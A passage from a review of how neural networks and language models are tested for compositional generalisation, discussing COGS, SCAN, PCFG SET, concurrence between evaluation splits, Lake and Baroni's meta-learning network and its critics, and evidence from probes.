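Wu, Manning and Potts found a similar problem in COGS in 2023. COGS numbers its variables by word position, and its training subjects never contain a prepositional phrase, so low-numbered variables such as x₁ almost never appear in the formula for such a phrase. A network can learn this accidental pattern as a rule. The researchers added filler words such as "um" and moved some objects to the front of the sentence, which changed the numbers and the word order. Accuracy on the "cake on the table" case rose from 0% to 20.5%.

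They also added phrases like "a man painting the spaceship", which raised accuracy to 24.7%. Moisio and colleagues doubted that numbering and word order explained this gain. If those were the cause, the phrases should help just as much when they appear only in subjects, where the test phrases go. In their replication, accuracy was 32% with the phrases in both subjects and objects, but 0.2% with the phrases only in subjects. This result is better evidence for type diversity.

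The order of terms in the training formulas, a surface feature, also affected results on SLOG. For questions like "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", models trained on formulas with terms in sentence order used the question mark more than once in 63.2% of their outputs. This fell to 18.1% when the terms were in a different but logically equivalent order. The two COGS cases with deeper nesting have a more basic flaw, because the correct formulas contain variable names that never occur in training. A network that treats each name as a separate symbol cannot learn these names.

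Moisio and colleagues conclude that researchers can't remove everything except composition from a dataset, because any dataset must have some vocabulary, format and distribution of lengths. They say researchers should therefore find out which properties affect the scores and control for them when comparing models. This counts against the hope behind PCFG SET that careful design could make composition the only way to score well. For example, the five-symbol limit on PCFG SET's argument strings made the localism scores hard to interpret.

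Artificial data is still useful, however, because mapping these properties requires data that researchers can change one property at a time. Nobody could produce 120 versions of English that differ only in the number of verbs and phrase patterns. The conclusion is a reason to use many variants of an artificial dataset instead of one.

A simplified test may also leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, object that SCAN, PCFG SET and COGS give the model the steps and their order, so that it only has to carry them out. In their own task, a Transformer sees a grid of digits before and after a series of moves and must find moves that produce the change. Their largest model solved 79.6% of an ordinary test set but only 55.3% of problems in which the moves interacted in more complicated ways. When they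 gave it all but the last move, its success rate rose to roughly what it had been on the ordinary test set.

### Words the model has already met

Researchers face the opposite problem with pretrained models, whose training data may contain too much. A held-out split of COGS works only if "hedgehog" never appears as an object anywhere in the model's training data. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, compare this requirement to a famous experiment in which children heard the invented word "wug" and had to produce its plural. If the experimenter had used "slug", a correct answer would have proved little, since the child might have remembered "slugs".

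T5, a Transformer pretrained on a large collection of web text, scored about 83% on the held-out COGS sentences. Replacing words like "hedgehog" with invented strings such as "bahufowu", which did not occur in that collection, lowered accuracy to between 64% and 69%. Replacing them with new vocabulary entries instead lowered it to between 6% and 32%.

Kim and colleagues interpret both drops as a sign that earlier work had overestimated compositional generalisation. For the invented strings, their control test suggests a different explanation. When the same strings appeared in familiar positions, accuracy was 70% to 78%, slightly below the 74% to 80% for lexical cases with new positions. T5 apparently had trouble with the strange words themselves, and the new positions added hardly any difficulty. The original score did overstate how well T5 handles an unknown word, but trouble with unknown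 words is not the same as a failure to recombine.

T5 did, however, fail to recombine the new vocabulary entries. Its accuracy was 38% to 79% in familiar positions and only 7% to 37% in new ones. Pretraining made this worse. A small T5 scored 75% without pretraining and 28% after the full amount. If the model had learned a general rule for nouns, the way a new noun entered its vocabulary should have made little difference.

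*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) confirmed that replacing the words lowers the scores of pretrained models but not of models trained from scratch. But exposure to the held-out words can't fully explain why pretraining helps. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that pretraining on other languages, or even on computer code, improved results on SCAN and COGS, although both are in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse.

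Structures are harder to control than words, because one can't replace "the cake on the table" with an invented kind of phrase. Removing such phrases from the pretraining data would mean searching an enormous and often private collection. Exposure to a structure also doesn't guarantee success on it. T5's pretraining data must have contained many subjects like this one, but four versions of the model scored between 0% and 5% on the structural cases in COGS. By contrast, the pretrained models that Jabbar and colleagues tested handled such subjects easily.

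The same question arises for models that match images with captions. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues asked whether rising scores reflect success on new pairings of objects and properties or on pairings seen in training. On artificial data, where they knew exactly which pairings each model had seen, accuracy fell steadily as the share of new pairings grew.

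### Asking for the rule

*Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) avoids the problem by holding out no test data. The researchers show a language model the whole dataset and ask it to write a program that produces every output from its input. The program should be short if the model has captured how the data are composed. Otherwise, it must list the examples one by one.

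In their task, the input is a string of four letters and the output a grid of 16 cells. Each letter has two possible values and controls four of the cells, so there are 16 examples in total. Xu and colleagues convert the model's program into a table of rules and count the letters and cells that each rule mentions. The ideal table has eight rules, one for each value of each letter, and each rule links one letter to four cells. Its size is 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A table that simply lists the examples has size 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Each wrong output adds 20, as if the program had to store that example separately. For a total size L between these limits, the score is

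C = 100 × (320 − L) / 280.

An ideal table with two wrong outputs, for instance, has L = 80 and scores about 86.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the differences between them are still informative. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 when each letter controlled one row of the grid, but 0.7 when each letter controlled four randomly chosen cells. Its programs for the random cells were still almost always correct, and would have counted as a success on accuracy alone, but they were practically lists of the examples. On the rows, GPT-4o wrote short programs that got nearly every output wrong.

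The method has two limits. Writing down a rule is a different skill from following one, and most people speak their native language correctly without being able to state its grammar. The method is also sensitive to surface details. When the cells that belonged together were placed at random instead of in rows, o3-mini's score fell by 95 points, even though the two layouts are equally compositional by Xu and colleagues' own measure, since eight rules of the same size describe either one.

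## Whether different compositionality tests measure the same thing

If details like the layout of a grid or the numbering of variables can change a score, two tests of compositional generalisation may measure different things. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Nobody can observe an ability directly, so social scientists often compare tests with one another. If two arithmetic tests rank pupils in much the same order, that is evidence of convergent validity. If each agrees less with a spelling test than with the other arithmetic test, that is evidence of discriminant validity.

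In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes looked for the first kind of evidence. Hupkes had also led the work on the five tests, so the study was partly a check on her own approach.

### Six models and eighteen splits

Sun, Williams and Hupkes used four datasets. SCAN and COGS are synthetic, while people wrote the questions in GeoQuery and Spider. GeoQuery has 880 questions about US geography, and the version of Spider in the study has 4,376 questions about various databases. In both, a model must turn an English question into a database query.

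They divided the data in 18 ways: eight for SCAN, two for COGS and four each for GeoQuery and Spider. Four of the 18 are ordinary test sets. Among the rest, some reserve long examples for the test set, some reserve whole sentence patterns, and some maximise compound divergence. Moisio and colleagues point out that one can calculate compound divergence from the inputs alone, whereas the principle of compositionality concerns how inputs map to meanings.

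Sun, Williams and Hupkes tested six models. They trained a unidirectional LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM and a Transformer from scratch on each task. The next two, T5 and BART, are pretrained Transformers. The sixth, Neural-BTG, combines a parser with a sequence-to-sequence network and was designed for compositional tasks. They trained each LSTM five times per split and each of the other models three times.

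The metric was sequence accuracy, ignoring differences in spacing. If spacing had counted, T5 would have scored zero on COGS instead of getting the highest score on its held-out split.

### Concurrence

The concurrence of two splits is the correlation between the scores that the same models get on each. Sun, Williams and Hupkes took the measure from earlier work on question answering. They calculated it with Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order of the models:

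τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of model pairs that the two splits rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. Here is an invented example with four models.

| Model | Split 1 | Split 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 50% |
| Q | 80% | 60% |
| R | 60% | 20% |
| S | 30% | 10% |

Four models make six pairs. Only P and Q change places between the two splits, so five pairs keep their order (C = 5), one pair reverses (D = 1), and τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Most scores on the second split are much lower, but this doesn't affect τ, which depends only on the order of the models. Identical orders give τ = 1 and reversed orders give τ = −1.

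Sun, Williams and Hupkes found the following averages.

| Splits compared | Mean concurrence |
|---|---|
| A split with itself, after retraining from different random seeds | 0.76 |
| All pairs of different splits | 0.22 |
| Two splits of human-written data | 0.54 |
| Two splits of synthetic data | 0.22 |
| One human-written and one synthetic | 0.19 |

An average concurrence of 0.22 means that two splits typically rank about 61% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits had a concurrence above 0.7, the study's threshold for high agreement.

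Random variation between training runs can't explain why agreement between different splits was as low as 0.22. It does limit how well two splits can agree, since a split's agreement with itself was only 0.76. But the standard correction for unreliable tests, designed for ordinary correlations, would raise 0.22 only to about 0.29 (0.22 divided by 0.76).

The higher figure for human-written data fits Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes's complaint that artificial data is a poor guide to natural language. But there were only two human-written datasets. Both require database queries, and their splits came from the same earlier study, so these similarities could explain their agreement as well as human authorship could.

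Some of the disagreement may come from scores that are too close together to rank. On SCAN's "jump" split, T5 scored 95% and the other five models scored between 0% and 0.4%, so the order of those five means almost nothing. On ordinary COGS sentences, five of the six models scored between 99.1% and 99.7%. Sun, Williams and Hupkes checked whether concurrence depended on average accuracy and found practically no correlation (r = 0.03). But if agreement were lower on both very hard and very easy splits, the two effects could cancel out in that correlation.

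When models' scores are close together, two tests can also agree by chance. One of the ten high values, 0.76, is between the ordinary split of Spider and a SCAN split on which five of the six models scored between 0% and 1.1%.

### Shared data and shared interpretation

The low agreement would not be a concern if it arose only because the splits test different properties, such as productivity for a length split and systematicity for the "jump" split. In that case, splits that apply the same strategy to different datasets should agree well.

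The tests did not measure the same thing. Sun, Williams and Hupkes found a mean concurrence of 0.32 for different datasets split with the same strategy, and 0.38 for the same dataset split with different strategies. Tests that shared a dataset therefore agreed slightly more than tests that shared an interpretation of compositionality. The gap is small, though, and the 0.32 figure comes from only 13 pairs of splits, six of which compare two ordinary splits.

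Sun, Williams and Hupkes got clearer evidence from a follow-up experiment. They made a length split for COGS, which had none, and compared the length splits of all four datasets.

| Accuracy on length splits | SCAN | COGS | GeoQuery | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one direction | 15.3% | 20.7% | 18.5% | 12.7% |
| LSTM, both directions | 11.8% | 24.9% | 16.2% | 14.0% |
| Transformer | 0.0% | 28.7% | 22.0% | 17.5% |
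| BART | 0.7% | 34.1% | 36.1% | 7.4% |
| T5 | 14.1% | 37.9% | 41.1% | 35.4% |
| Neural-BTG | 0.0% | 20.5% | 20.7% | 14.0% |

The one-directional LSTM came first on SCAN and fifth on each of the others. Mean concurrence was 0.16, ranging from −0.09 between SCAN and GeoQuery to 0.54 between COGS and GeoQuery. Without SCAN, the mean would be 0.34, which is still low for tests that are supposed to measure the same property.

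Even reversing a task can change the ranking. NACS uses the same material as SCAN, but the model must work out the command from the actions. BART scored 0.4% on SCAN's "jump" split and 67.6% on the NACS version.

The ten pairs with high concurrence don't support sorting tests by interpretation either. Only one pair applies the same strategy to two datasets. Five combine a held-out split with an ordinary one, so some held-out splits may mostly measure a model's general ability at the task.

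### New words, new rankings

Replacing words with invented strings lowers the scores of pretrained models and changes how models rank. Sun, Williams and Hupkes tried this on three of the datasets. On SCAN's "turn left" split, T5's score fell from 70.3% to 20.0% with strings that alternated consonants and vowels. The one-directional LSTM's score rose from 61.1% to 69.4%, a change well within the variation between its training runs. T5 dropped from first place to fifth, although the task had the same structure.

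The original "turn left" split had a concurrence of only 0.29 and 0.23 with its two altered versions. For COGS and GeoQuery, the values were between 0.54 and 0.69, so none of the altered splits reached the threshold for high agreement with its original.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes conclude that controlling the vocabulary can make different tests more consistent, but their evidence is weak. Average concurrence among the altered splits fell from 0.49 to 0.41. It rose from 0.63 to 0.66 without SCAN, and agreement with the unaltered splits rose from 0.25 to 0.26. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that vocabulary affects how models rank than that controlling it makes the tests more consistent.

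### What a label like "productivity" can promise

These results count against calling one architecture "more productive" than another without naming the dataset. The Transformer had the highest productivity score on PCFG SET, but in these experiments it got nothing right on SCAN's length split. The results don't refute the distinction between the five properties, because a network can handle longer inputs in one task and not in another. Hupkes and her original co-authors never claimed that a score on PCFG SET would carry over to other data.

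Tests of language models show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 53 models ranked on 48 benchmarks. Among social bias benchmarks, the race and gender versions of one benchmark agreed more closely than the gender versions of two different benchmarks. In another comparison, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. Some benchmarks also seemed mislabelled. When the researchers scored BBQ, a widely used bias test, by accuracy, its rankings were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

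Desai and colleagues warn that weak correlations don't prove a test is bad, because some useful measures combine things that need not correlate. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, adds up scores for five separate signs. Compositionality could be similar, with a network strong in one property and weak in another. That would explain disagreement between a test of productivity and a test of systematicity. It's a less convincing explanation for disagreement between two length splits, unless productivity itself has several parts.

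The original five tests may instead agree too much. On PCFG SET, the Transformer ranked first, ConvS2S second and LSTMS2S third on the ordinary test and four of the five property tests, if one uses the easier condition of the synonym test. Only the localism test gave a different order. Three models are far too few to tell whether the tests measure separate properties or mostly reflect how well each model learned PCFG SET.

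We might expect the tests of systematicity and productivity to overlap. Vegner and colleagues conjecture that a network at Hadley's weak level of systematicity can't be productive, because a sentence of a new length always puts some word in a position where it never appeared in training. They also conjecture that a strongly systematic network is fully productive. The second conjecture seems doubtful for real networks, which can learn to combine every word and still end a long output too soon.

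Sun, Williams and Hupkes did not include PCFG SET, and none of their splits resembles a test of substitutivity, localism or overgeneralisation. Their rankings are also coarse, because six models make only 15 pairs and ranking one pair differently lowers τ by 0.13. Nobody seems to have run all five tests on several datasets with a few dozen models, which would show whether tests of the same property agree with each other more than with tests of other properties.

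### Old names, new measures

*A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) sorts datasets by the five properties and lists PCFG SET as the only one that tests substitutivity, localism and overgeneralisation. It omits the synonym and idiom tests in translation, but few other researchers seem to have tested these three properties, and those who did often used the same names for different measures.

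*Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models* (Wold, Simon and colleagues, 2024) adapted three of the tests to language models that can consult a knowledge graph, a network of facts about how things are related. The graphs describe invented universities, and the models answer yes-or-no questions about them. Answering "Was Paper2 authored by the supervisor of GraduateStudent5?", for example, requires following two links in the graph.

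Wold and colleagues connect this question to substitutivity because "the supervisor of GraduateStudent5" can replace the name of the professor it refers to. They trained and tested models on questions with the same number of links and reported accuracy, but did not compare a model's answers to the two versions, so this is closer to an ordinary test. The best models scored 98% with two links, 85% with three and 69% with four, where guessing gives 50%. The number of possible sequences of links also rose, from 23 to 188, so the models had fewer examples of each. The scores therefore reflect how well the models learn rare sequences more than whether they treat equivalent phrases alike. Wold and colleagues conclude that the models learned whole sequences instead of single links and a way to combine them.

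The original consistency score would also have been less informative here than on PCFG SET. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always identical, so agreement on errors can't show whether a model treats two phrases as synonyms.

Their productivity test covers any unseen number of links, smaller or larger. Models trained on questions with three and four links scored only 60% to 64% on questions with two. Failing on shorter questions isn't a failure of productivity as Hupkes and her co-authors defined it.

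Tiffany Duneau changed the measures further in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, which compares quantum and neural models. It builds on *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing* (2024), which outlined how to adapt the five tests but ran only the productivity test. In both studies, each word corresponds to a component of the model, and the grammar of the text determines how the components connect. In Duneau's quantum models, the components were small quantum circuits simulated on an ordinary computer, and in the neural models they were small neural networks. The models read short stories about people moving between places and answered questions such as whether Alice is in the park.

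Duneau scores the gap between a model's accuracy on training data (a) and on the new data (b):

gap = max(0, a − b)

score = (1 − 2 × gap) × a

For example, a model with 90% accuracy on both the training data and the new data scores 0.90. A model with 100% on the training data and 90% on the new data scores 0.80, although it handles the new data equally well. This makes sense if the aim is to penalise memorisation, but it also means that a model with 100% on the training data and 75% on the new data scores 0.50, the same as one that guesses every answer.

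| Property | PCFG SET | Wold and colleagues | Duneau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Accuracy on unseen pairs of functions | Accuracy on unseen sequences of links | Accuracy gap on recombined stories |
| Productivity | Accuracy on inputs with more functions | Accuracy on an unseen number of links | Accuracy gap on longer stories |
| Substitutivity | Identical outputs after a synonym swap | Accuracy on ordinary test questions | Accuracy gap on stories with synonyms |
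| Localism | Identical outputs when working in steps | Not tested | Built into the model |
| Overgeneralisation | Rule-based answers to altered pairs | Not tested | Accuracy gap on examples with false training labels |

Duneau did not test localism because these models compute each phrase from its parts by design. That is reasonable for such models, but it makes localism an assumption about the architecture rather than an experimental finding. Duneau also changed the overgeneralisation test. Unlike the exceptions in PCFG SET, Duneau's have no pattern for a model to learn, because they are randomly chosen training examples with the wrong answer. A model that "overgeneralises" on this test is resisting noise, which is usually good. The quantum model did so with up to 30% false labels.

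The quantum and neural models scored within 5% of each other on productivity and substitutivity but differed by at least 10% on systematicity, where the quantum model did better. The properties were hard to separate because stories with more synonyms also tended to be longer. Duneau suggests that length may partly explain the falling accuracy on these stories.

### Where compositional tests fit among other tests

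*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) offers a broader classification, covering all research on generalisation in language processing. It describes each experiment along five axes and gives PCFG SET as an example of fully generated data. The other entries in the last column below follow from the paper's definitions.

| Axis | Main options | PCFG SET's held-out splits |
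|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical use, human cognition, whether the model learned the task as intended, fairness | Whether the model learned the task as intended |
| Type of generalisation | Compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, robustness | Compositional |
| What changes between the datasets | The inputs, the correct outputs for given inputs, or both | The inputs |
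| Source of the change | Natural differences, artificial splits of natural data, one generated dataset, fully generated data | Fully generated data |
| Where the change occurs | Between pretraining, training, finetuning or testing | Between training and testing |

Structural generalisation here concerns only form, such as whether a model chooses a grammatical verb ending. Unlike compositional generalisation, it requires no interpretation.

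These axes don't replace the five properties, because they describe how an experiment works and not which aspect of composition it targets. The systematicity and productivity tests would therefore get exactly the same entries. The taxonomy does distinguish the overgeneralisation test, where the inputs stay the same but the correct output depends on whether one follows the rule or the altered training examples. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues note that when training and test data contradict each other in this way, it is unclear which answer counts as good generalisation.

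Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 generalisation experiments from 449 papers, and the journal version of their review, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers over 700. Only 11% of the 619 experiments used fully generated data, but such data dominated research on compositional generalisation. The most common reason for studying compositional generalisation was practical, yet they knew of little evidence that more compositional models do better on natural language tasks.

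Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues found very few studies that compared results from different kinds of data, and asked for more. The concurrence experiments make one such comparison. These comparisons are harder with large language models, because researchers often assume, without checking, that the test data differs from the pretraining data. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues suggest learning from experiments on people, where nobody can control what the participants have already heard.

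## Whether behaviour can tell systematicity from pattern matching

All five tests judge a network by its outputs. This invites an objection that a better dataset can't remove:

1. A behavioural test examines a finite number of a network's outputs.
2. On any finite number of inputs, a large enough store of patterns could produce the same outputs as a set of rules.
3. A network that answers from such a store does not compose.
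4. Therefore no behavioural test can show that a network composes.

The second premise is true of a lookup table filled in with the right answers, but a trained network has to get its patterns from its training data, and PCFG SET never repeats an argument string. A complete table also wouldn't fit inside the network. An alphabet of 520 symbols gives about 38 trillion five-symbol strings, so "reverse" alone would need about 38 trillion entries for that length. The standard Transformer in *The Devil is in the Detail* had 44.7 million weights.

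A network that stores patterns can therefore do well only if those patterns apply to strings it has never seen. The imaginary learner with one rule for each pair of functions had such patterns, and it was composing to some extent, which makes the third premise doubtful. The narrower objection that a score doesn't show which rules a network has learned, or where they stop working, still holds.

Psychologists know this problem well. Vegner and colleagues describe a task in which an animal sees two red shapes and must then choose between two blue shapes and a mixed pair. Success seemed to show that the animal understood "same" and "different". Later experiments showed that some animals were responding only to how much the items in each set varied. Failure can mislead too, since a child may fail because she is distracted or uninterested.

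### Behaving systematically and having to

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why minds are systematic, which is a different question from whether a given network behaves systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the difference with a language of only four sentences, which could be "Ann saw Ann", "Ann saw Bill", "Bill saw Ann" and "Bill saw Bill". The most efficient way to store such a language is probably as a list, and a speaker who had the full list would behave perfectly systematically.

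If every speaker knows all four sentences and nobody knows just three, the list can't explain why, because a list missing one sentence would work just as well for the other three. A system that builds sentences from two names and a verb does explain it, since whatever it needs for "Ann saw Bill" is also enough for "Bill saw Ann". A test can show that a network behaves systematically on certain inputs, but not that the way it is built forces it to.

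One can also build a symbolic system with gaps, for instance by adding a rule that "Ann" may only be a subject. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this and say that symbolic systems are systematic "by default", because a gap takes extra work. The claim depends on what counts as extra work. They note that two other researchers, dissatisfied with this argument, looked for a stricter one in category theory.

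Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionists that neural networks either fail to behave compositionally or succeed only by implementing a symbolic system. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) sensibly treats these as separate questions. Behavioural evidence can settle whether networks fail, but whether a successful network implements a symbolic system depends on its inner workings and on philosophical decisions about what counts as such a system and as a satisfactory explanation.

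### A network trained to learn new languages

The best-known recent attempt to answer the challenge relies on behaviour. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used meta-learning, which means training a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning. They trained a standard Transformer with only 1.4 million weights on 100,000 such problems, each a miniature language with its own randomly generated grammar. In each problem, the network saw example phrases with their meanings, which were rows of coloured circles, and had to interpret a new phrase. Its weights stayed fixed during testing, so it had to infer each new language from the examples in its input.

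In the language they used for testing, four nonsense words stood for colours and three for functions. With English names for the functions, the rules were:

- "red thrice" means RED RED RED;
- "green surround red" means GREEN RED GREEN;
- "red after blue" means BLUE RED.

In the task's 14 examples, one colour word appeared only by itself, much like "jump" in SCAN. Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people, who saw the examples and answered 10 questions.

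| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave one circle per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "after" that kept the circles in word order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network's figures come from sampling its answers according to their probabilities. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got everything right. Lake and Baroni built in part of the resemblance to people by pairing some training questions with human-like wrong answers, at about the rate they had observed in people.

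The same approach cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" split from 99.27% to 0.22%, but it got nothing right on the length split. It also produced the Transformer that was nearly perfect on the lexical cases in COGS and failed on all the structural ones. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a meta-trained network handled combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

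Lake and Baroni wrote that they "successfully address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge". Their results count against the claim that a standard network can't learn to behave systematically on a task like this. But Lake and Baroni also say that the network's systematicity comes from the training data and is not inherent in the architecture. Fodor and Pylyshyn could have accepted that, because their challenge was about the architecture.

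### Three levels of failure

Goodale and Mascarenhas make this point too, but they also dispute that the network behaves systematically. They tested a version that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, and found that it failed at three levels.

The lowest level concerns phrases within one language. Lake and Baroni used ten test phrases. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 more with the same code and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 of the new phrases right under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

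They looked closely at one failure involving a colour word, here "blue", that had appeared only by itself. The network could interpret "blue surround blue after blue thrice" but often failed on "red surround blue after blue thrice", which should give BLUE BLUE BLUE RED BLUE RED. They compare this to a person who understands one sentence about Ann, Bill and Claire but not another of the same form. The comparison is a little unfair, because the correct answer to the all-blue phrase is six blue circles, so a network that got the order wrong would still give the right answer. The network's success on that phrase is therefore less impressive, which makes its failure on the other less surprising.

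At the next level, the network's accuracy depended on which words stood for which colours, although this should make no difference. On the phrase with red in it, the network was right 62% of the time when green was the colour seen only by itself, but 16% of the time when yellow was. Shuffling the order of the examples, as Lake suggested, raised overall accuracy on the phrase from 46% to 64%. Accuracy was still only 41% when yellow was the colour seen by itself, compared with between 60% and 76% for the other colours.

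The highest level concerns new kinds of rule. In training, every function produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word for repeating something three times, but not nine times or once. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks on slightly different mixtures of rules. One trained without any rules that output four circles couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, although its training included both shorter and longer outputs. Another, trained on all lengths equally often, struggled to generalise at all.

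Lake and Baroni had already answered part of this in their original paper, where they said that meta-learning would not help with problems unlike those in training. That covers the failures to repeat something once or nine times, but not the failures with ordinary phrases and colours. These seem to me the most damaging, because the network had practised on languages of this kind.

A better defence is that nobody has tested people on the new phrases, and people got about a fifth of the original ones wrong. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. They are surely right about repeating something four times, but they are guessing about the other phrases.

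One could also argue that training on a wider range of tasks, much as children practise many different skills, would solve the problem. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that GPT-4 scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task despite its very broad training. That result dates from 2023 and is weak evidence about current models.

### Interchangeable fragments

The narrower objection from outputs is hard to test without a precise definition of "pattern matching". *Faith and Fate* (2023) linked correct answers to computations that were common in training, but researchers could apply this explanation only after seeing which answers were right. Chang and colleagues proposed a definition based on fragments that the training data show to be interchangeable, which researchers can use to make predictions before seeing the answers.

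Suppose the hidden task is to compute (x₁ + x₂) × x₃, and a learner sees only five examples.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 2 | 10 |
| 2, 3, 2 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 3 | 15 |
| 2, 3, 3 | 15 |
| 1, 4, 7 | 35 |

The fragments (1, 4) and (2, 3) share two contexts, since each occurs with 2 and with 3 in third place, and their outputs match both times. A learner that requires two shared contexts (k = 2) will treat them as interchangeable, so it can infer that "2, 3, 7" gives 35 because "1, 4, 7" does. A learner that requires three (k = 3) can't. Neither learner can answer "6, 5, 7", because the fragment (6, 5) never appeared in training, although anyone who had noticed that the first two numbers are added would answer 77.

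Chang and colleagues define a learner's coverage as the inputs it can reach through such swaps. Coverage depends only on the training data and k, so researchers can calculate it before any training. The steps in their own tasks were random tables, so there was no rule such as addition for a network to learn. For k = 1 and 50 symbols, 5,000 examples were enough to cover every new combination of familiar steps. Real networks needed more evidence, and after training on 10,000 examples, they learned combinations with many shared contexts much faster than those with few.

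The definition also predicts a kind of failure. If the second number is added again at the end, as in (x₁ + x₂) × x₃ + x₂, then "1, 4, 2" gives 14 and "2, 3, 2" gives 13, so the outputs no longer show that "1, 4" and "2, 3" have the same sum. Chang and colleagues trained a network on a random task with this structure, using 50,000 of about 61,000 possible inputs. It reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but it had formed a separate internal state for each combination of intermediate result and second symbol, rather than one for each intermediate result. Training networks to write out the intermediate result helped, but did not fully solve the problem.

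### Sequences that do the same thing

Chang and colleagues define when pieces of an input are interchangeable. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls two sequences of functions composition equivalent if they always produce the same output from the same input. In PCFG SET, for example, "reverse reverse" is equivalent to "copy". A network can therefore have already learned what a new test sequence does from an equivalent sequence.

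Small Transformers were trained to give the final output of a sequence of functions directly. When the six functions were random one-to-one tables, no two sequences were equivalent, and the networks scored 0% on new sequences of every length from two to six. Adding a function that does nothing created equivalent sequences, and accuracy became nearly perfect.

Pruthi and colleagues also used six natural functions, such as sorting a string or extracting its vowels. Accuracy on new sequences was 4% when none had an equivalent in training and 70% when all did. However, the 4% comes from counting two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on just 1% of inputs. When the threshold was 95%, the networks scored 84% on sequences without an equivalent, so they didn't need a training sequence that did almost the same thing. They may have composed the functions, or they may have pieced answers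 together from training sequences that only sometimes gave the same output. The random tables give clearer evidence because no two sequences of tables were even roughly equivalent.

Networks that Pruthi and colleagues trained to write out each intermediate result were nearly perfect on new sequences of familiar length, with both sets of functions. But their accuracy fell when functions appeared in positions that had been rare in training. Pruthi and colleagues call this a problem of module coverage. To measure it for pairs of neighbouring functions, they compare each pair's share of the training data (p) with its share of the test data (q):

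D = Σ q log(q / p)

D is 0 if the shares are the same and grows as test pairs become rarer in training. It is infinite if a test pair never occurs in training, as with "swap repeat" in the systematicity test on PCFG SET. By this measure, that test is as hard as possible.

By the other measure, testing a network on "swap repeat" is easier than it looks, because training can include the equivalent "swap copy repeat". There are 1,000 possible trios of functions, and by a rough count the training data contain a couple of hundred examples of a typical one. Pruthi and colleagues argue that a sequence should count as unseen only if its overall effect is new, which would rule out "swap repeat". The test still has some value, because a network has to learn that "copy" changes nothing before it can benefit from those examples.

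The same issue affects tests of language models. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to predict the outputs of computer programs. Its accuracy improved substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that did the same thing as those being tested, but only slightly otherwise.

### Evidence from inside the network

Because a network's outputs reveal only so much about how it works, some researchers look at its internal states. This is different from studying compositional behaviour, which McCurdy and colleagues defined in 2024 as a model's tendency to get an input right if it gets the parts right. Vegner and colleagues object that this definition ignores the training data, so a model could satisfy it without combining anything new. They want researchers to support claims about systematic behaviour with evidence about representations.

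Most of this evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers used to predict some property from a network's internal states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Vegner and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and others in which a probe recovered the hidden variables of a task from a Transformer's states. On new tasks, the Transformer did not use this information and failed.

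*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* reports a similar gap in twelve older language models. One task tested whether a sentence still follows when an adjective is removed. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "the alleged thief was arrested" does not imply that a thief was arrested. Another tested whether an adjective still applies when the noun is replaced with a more general one. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. Probes of the models' internal representations did better than chance in every model. The models' own answers varied widely, and instruction tuning lowered one Llama 2 model's score on the first task from 78.0 to 18.0 out of 100.

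The models' answers may not measure composition, though. Three models from different families scored exactly 78.49 on the adjective task, and five of the twelve scored exactly 33.33 on the inference task. If the two possible answers were equally common, a model that always gave the same one would score 33.33. So some of these models were probably not responding to the phrases, and instruction tuning may only have changed which answer they gave by default. The probes have the opposite weakness. The researchers trained them on the correct answers, so a probe may have learned part of the task itself.

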